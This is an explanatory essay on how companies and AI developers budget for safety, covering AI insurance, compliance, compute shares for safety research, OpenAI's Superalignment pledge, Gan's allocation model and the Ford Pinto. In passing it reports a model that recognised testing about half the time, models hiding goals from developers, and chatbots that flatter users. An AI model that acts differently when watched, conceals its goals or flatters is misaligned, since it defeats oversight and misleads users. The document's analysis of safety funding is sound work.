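Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. An Aon executive quoted by aicentral thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault in a popular model that produced thousands of claims at once. Better testing by one deployer does little to reduce that risk, so insurers have less reason to offer that deployer a discount.

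A few specialists sell cover for AI. Munich Re insures against model errors for up to $50 million. Armilla tests models before it insures them and may refuse to cover uses such as medical diagnosis, according to ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?*. From January 2027, Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy for AI agents that exceed their authority, act without required approval or expose data, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

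The largest AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. Specialist insurers estimate these developers' possible liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though the insurers have an interest in making the need look large. The head of one of them, Testudo, told The Wall Street Journal that developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". According to CBS News, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Premiums therefore can't give developers a reason to prevent losses that no insurer will cover.

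There seems to be no public evidence that any insurer, including Armilla, charges less for better AI risk management. Whether a company gets cover can still depend on Armilla's tests, which is an incentive to manage risk. A company can ask an insurer to quote with and without the proposed programme. If the quotes are the same, the budget request shouldn't include a saving on premiums.

Insurance could even discourage honest reporting of safety problems. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes use a problem reported under September's accord to deny cover to a company's directors. He meant this to give the voluntary accord some force, but directors who could lose their personal cover because of a report may prefer not to receive one.

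### What a compliance budget buys

Compliance is probably the quickest of these arguments to secure funding. A finance director who would dispute every estimate of reputation or expected loss will usually accept a legal deadline, without needing to know the chance of an accident. Competitors must also obey the law, so the company is at less of a disadvantage if it spends first. But a budget tied to a deadline can disappear when the deadline moves, as Europe's deadline for high-risk AI systems did.

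A law can also make a company's existing safety commitments harder to abandon. SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, so a manager who wants to skip a test required by the framework would be asking the company to break the law. Safety staff can raise this when arguing over a launch, even if the fine is small.

But the company writes the framework itself, so its lawyers have a reason to keep its promises vague. A developer that promises forty named tests before each release breaks the law if it runs thirty-nine. If it promises only "appropriate testing", it may run ten and be hard to catch. A developer can also spend heavily to publish every required document on time without making its models any safer.

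Some rules require much less than good practice does. An airline can meet the EU's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system by adding one sentence above its chatbot, but that sentence would not have corrected the wrong answer Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt. Other rules require real safeguards, such as the filters that suppliers of image generators need under the EU's ban on fake intimate images.

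Shavell also points out that companies "need merely adhere" to safety regulation and don't pay for the harm that remains. Suppose the deployer with €10 million in revenue could cut its chance of a €300,000 fine from 20% to 2% by spending €40,000 on notices and record-keeping. That would save €54,000 on average, so the company would spend the money. Another €60,000 of testing would halve the chatbot's wrong answers but save at most €6,000 in expected fines, because only a 2% chance of a fine remains. If those wrong answers cost customers €200,000 a year, the testing would save customers €100,000 a year, but a company that budgets only for compliance still wouldn't fund it.

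## How leading AI developers fund safety work

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they still decide how many people and chips to devote to safety. Chips can be harder to get for safety work than people, because a developer needs the same chips to serve customers and build its next model. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that computing power used for safety research does neither.

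### Ways to set the budget

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips for research and expects to have twice as many in a year. It could reserve a fixed share for safety, say 6%, which would give its safety researchers 6,000 chips now and 12,000 next year. Outsiders can compare this share between companies and over time. But 6% may be far too little for a dangerous model, or more than the researchers can use well. A company can also reach its target by relabelling work it would have done anyway as safety work.

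Alternatively, the company could ring-fence 6,000 chips for safety work, so managers can't move them to another purpose, even temporarily for a product team three weeks from a launch. But if the number stays the same while the company doubles in size, safety's share falls to 3%.

Many projects get their chips by bidding for them case by case. Managers with short time horizons will tend to prefer a better model within months to preventing harm they may never see, so chips may not go to their best use, even though bidding should in principle achieve this.

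With a release condition, the company instead decides what a model must achieve before launch and spends whatever that takes. It might require that expert testers fail to get instructions for a biological weapon out of the model in 1,000 hours of trying. This method bases spending on the danger instead of a set budget, but the cost is open-ended and rivals may not bear it.

OpenAI's recent experience shows both the strength and the weakness of such conditions. According to Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the company found that its new Astra model was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, an expensive step, to tighten security and run more tests. But Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and OpenAI released it even though the testers said they couldn't determine whether it was safe. Since 2025,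 OpenAI's safety framework has also allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. A condition protects the public only if the company treats inconclusive tests as failed ones, and Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause partly because its tests had become so ambiguous.

Release conditions also do little to support research on models that don't exist yet, because there is no launch to delay. A developer that wants this research has to fund it another way, and OpenAI tried to do so with the industry's best-known safety budget.

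### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on this problem over four years.

In 2023, OpenAI promised safety work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, though many people remember the promise as 20% of all its computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the company had 100 units at the time and doubled that every year. The promised 20 units would equal 10% of its computing power after one year and 5% after two.

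| Years after the pledge | Total computing power | 20% of the original amount | Share of the current total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 2 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 3 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 20 | 1.25% |

The pledge also set no minimum for any one year, so OpenAI could supply very little at first and say the rest was coming. It was unclear whether "secured" included chips the company had ordered but not received. An outsider would have struggled to prove a breach before the summer of 2027.

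The team didn't last that long. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never fulfilled the commitment, citing about six people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total never came close to the promised 20%. In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

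OpenAI's growth can't plausibly explain a share that low. For 20% of the 2023 amount to equal 2% of the total, OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow tenfold in the roughly ten months the team existed. OpenAI probably didn't plan to provide most of the 20% later either, since it disbanded the team. But the sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. The two reports may also share some sources, so the second is weaker confirmation than it seems.

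Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned that May and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI said it would spread the team's remaining members across its other research groups. Neither response gave a figure for the computing power the team had received.

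OpenAI had announced something like a ring-fenced budget, but the researchers apparently had to compete for chips case by case and lost. A more precise pledge, such as a number of chip-hours per quarter, might have helped them, because they could have documented a shortfall by October 2023, while their team still existed. Someone outside the product side of the company would also have needed the authority to release the chips.

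### Anthropic's disclosure of 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. About 6% of the computing power used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) dates the sample to 13–20 July and lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) among the work counted.

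Safety work accounted for 12% of the research that AI agents carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that 12% of all research computing was AI-driven, but Soni and Infobae agree on the first reading. If they are right, AI-driven research used at most about half of all research computing, because 12% of half is already the 6% that safety received overall. If it used a quarter, safety received 4% of the rest.

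One week is a small sample, and safety's share of computing power could change even if the safety work didn't. Suppose research uses 100 units of computing power in the sample week, including 6 for safety and 40 for one large training run. If that run had ended just before the week began and nothing had replaced it, the same safety work would have made up 10% of the total instead of 6%.

The figure also depends on how Anthropic counts work that serves both safety and capability. Training a model to admit when it doesn't know something, for instance, makes it both safer and more useful. Soni reports that Anthropic counted computing power as capability work if it advanced both equally, and therefore called its figures conservative. Suppose that, of 100 units of computing power, 6 mainly serve safety, 10 serve both equally and 84 mainly serve capability. Anthropic's rule gives a safety share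 of 6%, while splitting the shared units evenly would give 11% and counting them all as safety would give 16%.

Dean and Larsen (2026) use an even stricter rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes a way to verify that companies are slowing down. They count work as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, however much it also improves safety. If 2 of the 6 safety units also improved capabilities even slightly, the safety share would fall to 4%.

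Strict rules about what counts as capability research make it harder for companies to relabel it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to avoid it, and would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would be even simpler, but a limit on that total would leave companies no spare computing power to use for safety. If safety budgets were classified strictly, a developer that wanted to report a high safety share might avoid a project that would prevent a lot of harm but would also improve the product.

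Two companies could also report different shares for the same spending if they divided it by different totals. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a company's disclosure:

| Use | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities, including safety research | 4% |
| Serving customers | 21% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
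| Idle | 7% |

The 4% in the second row is about 6% of this company's research computing, which happens to match Anthropic's figure. If the company also counted its misuse classifiers, it could claim that 8% of all its computing went to safety.

Even if measured perfectly, the share of computing power spent on safety would miss much of what safety costs. Anthropic itself cautioned, Infobae reports, that safety research usually needs less computing power than training the largest models. Someone who spends a month reading an agent's logs for signs of deception costs a lot in salary but uses very few chips. The share also leaves out any sales a company loses by restricting or delaying its products. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange in which Amodei defended the company's record by citing its aggressive filtering of biology requests and its delay of the Mythos model,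 among other decisions. His critic Nathan Calvin had pointed to the company's massive use of computing power to speed up AI research, which the share does reflect, since nearly all of the remaining 94% was capability work.

The case for publishing the number anyway is that outsiders could check it. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic calls computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research and plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job with its owner, chip type and time, publish a breakdown every two weeks or so, and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that are not capability research. An independent auditor would then check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including the disclosure in the framework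 that SB 53 already requires, so that misreporting would carry a penalty. Such a breakdown from OpenAI in 2023 would have shown how much computing power Superalignment received, which outsiders instead had to learn from anonymous sources.

### Headcount, publications and the call for a third

Counting safety staff includes work that needs few chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that about 16 people at the company were still working on the long-term safety of very capable AI, down from around 30. But after a reorganisation, a researcher may do the same work under a different title, and an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could be counted as safety staff or not. Headcount also doesn't show whether researchers have the resources they need. OpenAI's Superalignment team had well-known scientists but, according to its members,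 too few chips.

Publications are the easiest measure for an outsider to collect. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimated the safety share of developers' published research and found a clear downward trend at Anthropic. It suggests that people judging by recent output alone might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. The trend may have an innocent explanation, since Anthropic's safety research may have kept its share while the teams behind products such as Claude Code began publishing more. The sample is also small, with 86 posts from Anthropic and 59 from OpenAI. And developers have commercial reasons to keep their best capability research secret, which makes safety look like a larger part of their work than it is.

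These measures can differ widely for the same company. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion a year on computing power for research and $2 billion on research staff. If safety gets 6% of the computing power and 15% of the staff budget, it receives $480 million plus $300 million, or 7.8% of the $10 billion total.

That would still be far below what some scientists want. In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others, cited by Gan, called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The developer in the example would have to spend $3.3 billion, more than four times as much as it does now. However, "ethical use" might cover some work that it currently counts elsewhere.

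*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a minor forum post, proposes that developers commit a share of their computing power to safety that rises with capability. The share would reach 25% by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and would increase after that. For comparison, the post gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 169. The 25% figure is based partly on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital costs.

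The nuclear comparison shows that an industry can survive spending a quarter of its capital on safety, but not that a quarter is the right amount for AI. Engineers know what a reactor's containment building costs and what it does, while nobody knows how much research it will take to control a very capable AI. The best budget depends on what the next dollar would achieve. A developer that quadrupled its safety budget in a year might not find enough good researchers to spend it on. Still, a crude minimum of a third, or even a tenth, could be closer to what society needs than a developer's own calculation, which will probably count only its owners' losses.

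### Does safety work pay for itself?

Developers would not need a minimum for safety work if it earned back its cost. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the returns on safety are unclear, but also that the market will reward trustworthy systems. Both could be true, since customers may pay more for a model they trust only until rivals offer one too. But a company also writes a prospectus to attract investors, so Anthropic's optimism is weak evidence. Some investors may expect safety to cost them money, since Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that the company's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some to discount its shares.

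The best historical evidence for Anthropic's optimism is training with human feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike and Amodei, wanted to give an AI system a goal that is hard to write down. They showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip came closer to a backflip. They trained a second AI model to predict these choices, and the robot learned to do backflips by seeking high scores from that model. The work was partly safety research, because a system that pursues a badly specified goal may do something its designers never wanted.

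In 2022, OpenAI used the method to train its language models to follow instructions, this time by having people compare the models' answers. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The company used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it launched later that year.

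Few investments have paid so well, but this is one success, chosen with hindsight. An estimate of the average return on safety research would have to include the projects that never improved a product. The benefit to safety is also less clear than the benefit to sales. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences can produce a chatbot that flatters its users, a problem that daily.dev's summary also mentions. ChatGPT's success also brought far more money and competitors into AI, which intensified the race that worries safety researchers. Under Anthropic's counting rule, much of the training on people's preferences would now probably count as capability work.

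A more basic objection to funding safety because it sells is that this can favor work that prevents less harm. Suppose a developer has two proposals, each costing $20 million. The first would reduce the chatbot's factual errors, bringing in $50 million in sales and sparing users $30 million of harm. The second would look for ways to detect a model that hides its goals from its developers. It would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm to the public but bring in no sales, because customers can't see whether a model has hidden goals. A developer that funds only safety work that sells would choose the first proposal.

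ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that funding sources in China determine which kinds of safety work survive. Independent safety groups have almost no money, while some companies try to profit by selling safety as a service. Such a company can charge a bank to test the bank's chatbot, but it would struggle to find a customer for research on controlling models that don't exist yet.

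Staff asking for money can still use the commercial argument for safety work that improves the product. Using it for all safety work is risky, because a finance director who has accepted that safety pays for itself will reasonably cut any project that doesn't.

### When safeguards get cheaper

Some safety work reduces the cost of other safety work. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI models that check conversations for dangerous requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. In early 2025 it reported that its first version had cut the success rate of simulated attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. But the classifiers increased the computing power needed to serve customers by 23.7%, and Claude refused slightly more ordinary requests (an extra 0.38%).

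A year later, Anthropic reported a new version that needed only about 1% more computing power and refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The main change was to check conversations in two stages. First, a program that uses very little computing power reads Claude's internal signals while it works on an answer. A larger classifier examines the conversation only if these signals look suspicious.

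For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing power to serve customers, the extra cost would fall from $2.37 billion to $100 million. A finance director who rejected the first version as too expensive should therefore consider the second. If the developer was going to run the classifiers anyway, the research that produced the second version would save it almost $2.3 billion a year, and that return would appear in its accounts.

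The example also shows a problem with judging a company by the share of its computing power it uses for safety. If this developer counted its classifiers towards that share, it would seem to have cut its safety effort by more than $2 billion, even though its customers were at least as well protected. Some safety costs will not fall like this. For example, a laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices grow a virus takes months, however good the software becomes.

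### Gan's model of who should give up computing power

Safeguards that use less computing power free some chips, but a large increase in safety research would require taking chips from other work. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether those chips should come from serving customers or from capability research. In Gan's model, a regulator divides one developer's computing power to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator must keep customers' losses within a set limit and can't delay any new capability by more than 12 months.

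The model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts. This period lasts 18 months if the regulator changes nothing. At the start, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, customers 45% and safety research 5%, which is close to Anthropic's reported share of research computing. Total computing power doubles every six months.

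Both kinds of research have diminishing returns. The pace of capability research depends on the square root of its computing power, so halving its share cuts its pace at any given moment to 71%. Because computing power keeps growing, this delays the end of the period by only about four months. The rate at which safety research adds knowledge, compared with its starting rate, is

½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

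where s is safety's share. Half of the learning needs no computing power of its own, since a developer also learns from studying the models it has already released. Tripling safety's share to 15% therefore raises the rate of learning by only 37%.

The danger at any moment is

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

where h is the monthly danger of having a model of the current capability, k is the danger of each step to a more capable one, and S is the safety knowledge gained so far. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later danger. Slowing capability research has mixed effects, because researchers learn more before each new step but people live with each level of danger for longer.

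In the main example, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff period. Because value is proportional to the square root of the customers' share of chips, that share can fall from 45% to 35.2% (0.885² × 45%). The difference goes to safety research, whose share rises from 5% to 14.8%. Gan then asks where the next chip should come from, which depends on what happens to the capability research chips after the takeoff period.

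| Can customers use the freed chips? | Danger removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | Danger removed per unit of lost service, if capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, all of them at once | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| No | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If customers can use all the freed chips, slowing capability research substantially harms them by delaying the chips' delivery, so customers should give up computing power for safety work now. If they can't use the chips, a delay does them little harm, and capability research should contribute computing power too. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of the computing power.

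Anthropic's prospectus partly supports each case. The company describes its computing power as a single pool that it can move between uses, but warns that it may end up with leased equipment that doesn't suit its needs. Its accounts probably matter more. Gan calculates that at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers. In the model, capability research becomes the cheaper source of computing power once it takes more than about 64% of the total, even if customers could use every freed chip, because a small cut then causes little delay. The comparison is rough, since some of the 73% pays for safety research and internal use.

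Capability research should also contribute more chips as the limit on customers' losses rises, because customers value each remaining chip more when they have fewer. If customers can lose 34.5% of their service instead of 11.5%, taking chips from capability research sacrifices less value than taking them from customers, whatever happens to the freed chips.

The regulator gets the best results by putting more computing power into safety early, because early knowledge reduces every later danger. With the 11.5% budget, this lowers the modeled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers these probabilities by less than one further percentage point.

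These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%. Someone who thinks safety research achieves much less has no reason to accept the 51%. The choice between customers and capability research depends less on the starting risk, because the 63.5% threshold is the same whether that risk is 75% or 25%.

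Gan also finds that committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capability. This is an argument for fixed shares, provided that the developer is strict about which dual-purpose work it counts as safety.

In the model, the regulator can observe every chip and enforce any allocation, and the developer has no aims of its own. A real developer would also lose sales. If revenue fell in proportion to the value of the service, a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue would lose $6.9 billion a year, though it might recover some of that by charging more for scarce computing power. Most of the benefit would go to outsiders, so the developer's owners would be unlikely to choose this allocation unless a regulator required it.

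## When safety is treated as a duty and not an investment

An AI developer may owe outsiders protection even if its owners would gain too little from it to justify the cost. Companies already treat some spending as a duty. When a caterer sends an airline an invoice for $40,000, the finance department doesn't calculate the return on paying it. The airline owes the money, and would still owe it if the caterer couldn't afford to sue and no other supplier would ever hear that the airline hadn't paid.

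The duty-based argument treats some safety spending as an obligation. People have a claim against a company that puts them in serious danger without their agreement when it could reasonably have avoided doing so. That claim doesn't depend on whether respecting it is profitable, so the lack of a financial return doesn't justify refusing to spend the money. Most people accept this for physical injury. It is more contestable for smaller harms, such as a customer paying full fare because an airline's chatbot gave the wrong answer, though even then the airline caused the loss.

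Treating safety as a duty is different from saying that ethics pays in the long run, which is a forecast about profits. Suppose two managers each ask for $600,000 to improve the chatbot, one because she expects customers to reward the airline and the other because he thinks the airline owes passengers correct answers. A study showing that customers never notice the improvement would defeat only the first manager's argument.

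However, his argument doesn't establish how much to spend on safety, because a duty to avoid endangering people, unlike an invoice, has no stated amount. Testing can't remove every error, so someone has to decide when to stop, and that seems to require weighing harm against money. The best-known attempt to do this is still widely cited as an example of corporate callousness.

### Ford's price on a death

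In 1973, Ford staff compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks in rollovers with the value of avoiding the resulting deaths, injuries and damage. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) published the figures.

| | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
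| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of modifying cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

Ford's 1973 cost analysis dealt with rollovers, and Ford prepared it in response to a rule that the federal road safety regulator was considering, as Viscusi (2015) points out in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*. It covered a year's sales by every manufacturer in the United States, and it counted the cost to society of deaths, not Ford's legal bills. Ford's small car, the Pinto, had by then been on sale for more than two years, so the analysis can't have determined its design. The analysis therefore doesn't show what the popular story claims, which is that Ford knew the Pinto caught fire when another car hit it from behind, worked out that compensating the victims would be cheaper than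 an $11 repair, and left the car as it was.

The Pinto may not have been unusually deadly. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites figures gathered by the law professor Gary Schwartz, in which the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars each year, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. But its death rate in rear-end fires was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars.

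There is still a reasonable case that Ford traded safety for profit, although the famous table is poor evidence for it. Another internal document, from 1971, recommended delaying fuel-system protection until 1976 to save $20.9 million. Unlike the table, it concerned Ford's own cars and money. In 1978 a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy burned in a Pinto, and the judge cut the award to $3.5 million.

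### What was wrong with the analysis

The arithmetic is correct, but the $200,000 value for a death is much harder to defend. Viscusi says Ford took the figure from typical court awards, which mainly replace a victim's lost income, while other accounts trace it to an estimate by the regulator. Either way, it leaves out most of what people would pay to avoid being killed.

Economists estimate that amount from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 workers gets $910 a year for accepting a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation was using that figure when Viscusi wrote. Consumer prices had risen about fivefold since 1973, so $9.1 million equals roughly $1.7 million in 1973 dollars. At that value, the benefits are about $320 million, more than twice the cost. Americans were poorer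 in 1973 and would probably have paid less for safety, but any value above about $690,000 per death reverses the memo's conclusion.

Viscusi therefore thinks companies should calculate with better numbers, and cites General Motors as a warning against not calculating at all. In 2014 GM recalled cars with an ignition switch that the company linked to 13 deaths. Its 315-page investigation mentioned no economic study of the switch or of any other safety question. Staff used the term "GM nod" for meetings where everyone agreed to a fix knowing that nobody would carry it out. At $9.1 million each, preventing 13 deaths was worth $118 million, more than the recall's estimated cost of $100 million, so a calculation would have favored the recall. By January 2015 the official handling compensation had accepted 50 death claims.

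Viscusi suspects that GM gave up such studies because juries punished carmakers for them, though he concedes that the link is unproven. An earlier experiment, reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000), makes it plausible. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service considered hypothetical cases, and they awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risk against cost. They also awarded more when the company had put a higher value on safety, apparently because they took that value as a starting point, so a company that had used a value of $9.1 million could pay more than one that had used $200,000.

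Hindsight explains part of the jurors' reaction. They compare $11 with one burned child and forget the millions of cars in which the $11 would have prevented nothing. But they may also be objecting that the total adds up gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person, when some people save $11 and others are burned. A better value wouldn't fix that. Viscusi's own standard for a product is the level of safety that fully informed customers would choose, but the Pinto's buyers weren't fully informed, and their passengers didn't choose the car. This is a good reason not to decide by the total alone, but a weak reason not to calculate it.

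### The British rule of gross disproportion

British health and safety law requires a calculation but weights it in favor of the people at risk. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the Court of Appeal's definition from a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. Under that definition, the mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

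HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into a ratio. A company can reject a measure if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

where the factor rises with the danger. There is no fixed formula for it, but HSE describes rules of thumb: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In the checklist's example, a chemical plant has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Over 25 years the expected harm is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

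Suppose a private hospital uses an AI system to check drug doses. A safeguard would prevent £200,000 of expected harm to patients, for which the hospital would otherwise pay £40,000 in compensation. The table applies three tests, with a disproportion factor of 3.

| Cost of the safeguard | Hospital's own return | Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | Gross disproportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | Buy | Buy | Buy |
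| £150,000 | Refuse | Buy | Buy |
| £500,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Buy |
| £700,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

If the safeguard costs £150,000, the decision depends on whether the hospital counts harm to patients that it won't have to pay for. At £500,000, even counting all the harm doesn't justify the cost, and the hospital buys the safeguard only because the rule gives harm three times the weight of cost.

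The rule differs from ordinary analysis in other ways too. A company can't use a calculation to avoid a statutory duty or to justify an intolerable risk, and it can depart from established good practice only if it shows that its alternative is at least as effective. HSE's checklist also caps the discount rate for future health and safety benefits at 1.5%. At that rate, preventing £1 million of harm 30 years from now is worth £640,000 today, compared with £57,000 at 10%.

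With a factor of 10, the developer that could pay $2 billion at a time to halve the chance of a $20 trillion disaster would have to pay nine times. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports six payments, and the owners' interest supports only two. A developer that served only its owners would therefore fall seven payments short, four of them because it ignored harm to outsiders. It could justify those four without giving safety any special weight.

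Ford wouldn't clearly have broken the rule. Even at $200,000 a death, the cost was 2.8 times the benefit, which is above the starting point of 2 for low public risks but well below the one for high risks. Since 180 deaths a year was less than one for every million Americans, an inspector might have treated the risk as low, started from 2 and agreed with Ford. The result would have depended more on the value placed on each death than on the factor.

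Economists can fairly object that the rule wastes money. If the hospital could prevent £1 million of harm by spending the £500,000 on cleaner wards, the dosing safeguard is the wrong purchase. But that matters only if the hospital would spend the money on the wards, and a company that turns down a safety measure may keep it instead.

### Combining financial and ethical reasons

For *Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments* (2025), Ganapini, Berente and colleagues interviewed 34 managers about why their companies paid for AI governance. Some cited doing the right thing or living up to the company's values, and others cited compliance, risk management or market value. The financial approach had a reputation for getting results because it aimed at things managers could measure, but it could become short-sighted and look insincere. The ethical approach brought accountability and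 senior involvement, but it was often too vague to act on.

Ganapini and colleagues recommend combining duty and investment as reasons for safety work. This works well when both reasons support the same work, as they do for making a chatbot give correct answers about fares. It helps less with research on detecting hidden goals in AI models, which might protect the public but bring in no sales. In that case, the company has to decide which reason comes first, and a "holistic" view offers no way to decide.

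The order also matters when returns fall. Suppose a company approves a $1.1 million programme because it is expected to avoid $1.3 million of losses, and a year later better data lowers the estimate to $900,000. By the reasoning in its budget request, the company should cut the programme, even if the danger to customers hasn't changed. Ganapini and colleagues warn of short-term thinking but don't report a company cutting a programme for this reason. The worry is still realistic, because many finance executives say they would cut discretionary spending to meet an earnings target.

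Treating safety as a duty doesn't obviously protect its budget better than treating it as an investment, because a duty protects a budget only if someone can enforce it. OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team and Anthropic's promise to pause didn't depend on a financial return, but neither promise lasted.

### What directors may spend, and who can object

Company law gives directors more freedom to spend on safety than they sometimes suggest. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and without a conflict of interest. A board that spends $1.1 million testing a chatbot can nearly always argue that this serves the company in the long run. British law requires directors to promote the company's success for its shareholders while considering its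 effect on the community.

Directors have a weaker legal defense if they say that shareholders will never benefit. In the standard example, Michigan's Supreme Court made Ford pay a large dividend in 1919 after Henry Ford had said he wanted to use the company's profits to help workers and car buyers, although the court let him expand his factories. In 2010 a Delaware court rejected an anti-takeover measure that the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had defended as protecting its culture of public service. Directors therefore have a legal reason to describe safety spending as an investment even when they sincerely consider it a duty.

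Shareholders can also sue when a company does too little about safety. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. The suit alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. But any money recovered in such a suit goes to the company, not the victims, and directors can usually defeat one by showing that they made a genuine effort to monitor the danger.

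A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, has a social purpose in its charter. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance that purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. They can therefore openly approve safety spending that will never pay for itself. However, the law sets no minimum for that spending, and only shareholders can enforce the balance, not the other people it is supposed to benefit. Those shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a 2% stake in Anthropic would be worth $40 billion, so listing its shares would make it much easier for shareholders to qualify. A shareholder who qualified would still have to prove much more than that the safety budget was small.

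Anthropic's structure may matter more than the statute. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a column on the company's prospectus, explains that the company's seven founders will jointly control 50.1% of the votes and that public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9%. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, overseen by experts in AI safety and public policy, can elect a majority of the board, so it could choose directors who would spend more on safety than investors want. The column says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety. The prospectus says that the company "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve its purpose.

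### Duties on a limited budget

A finance director may accept all of this and reply that the budget is still limited. If every safety request is a duty, the company can't rank them, and the department that protests most strongly will get the most money.

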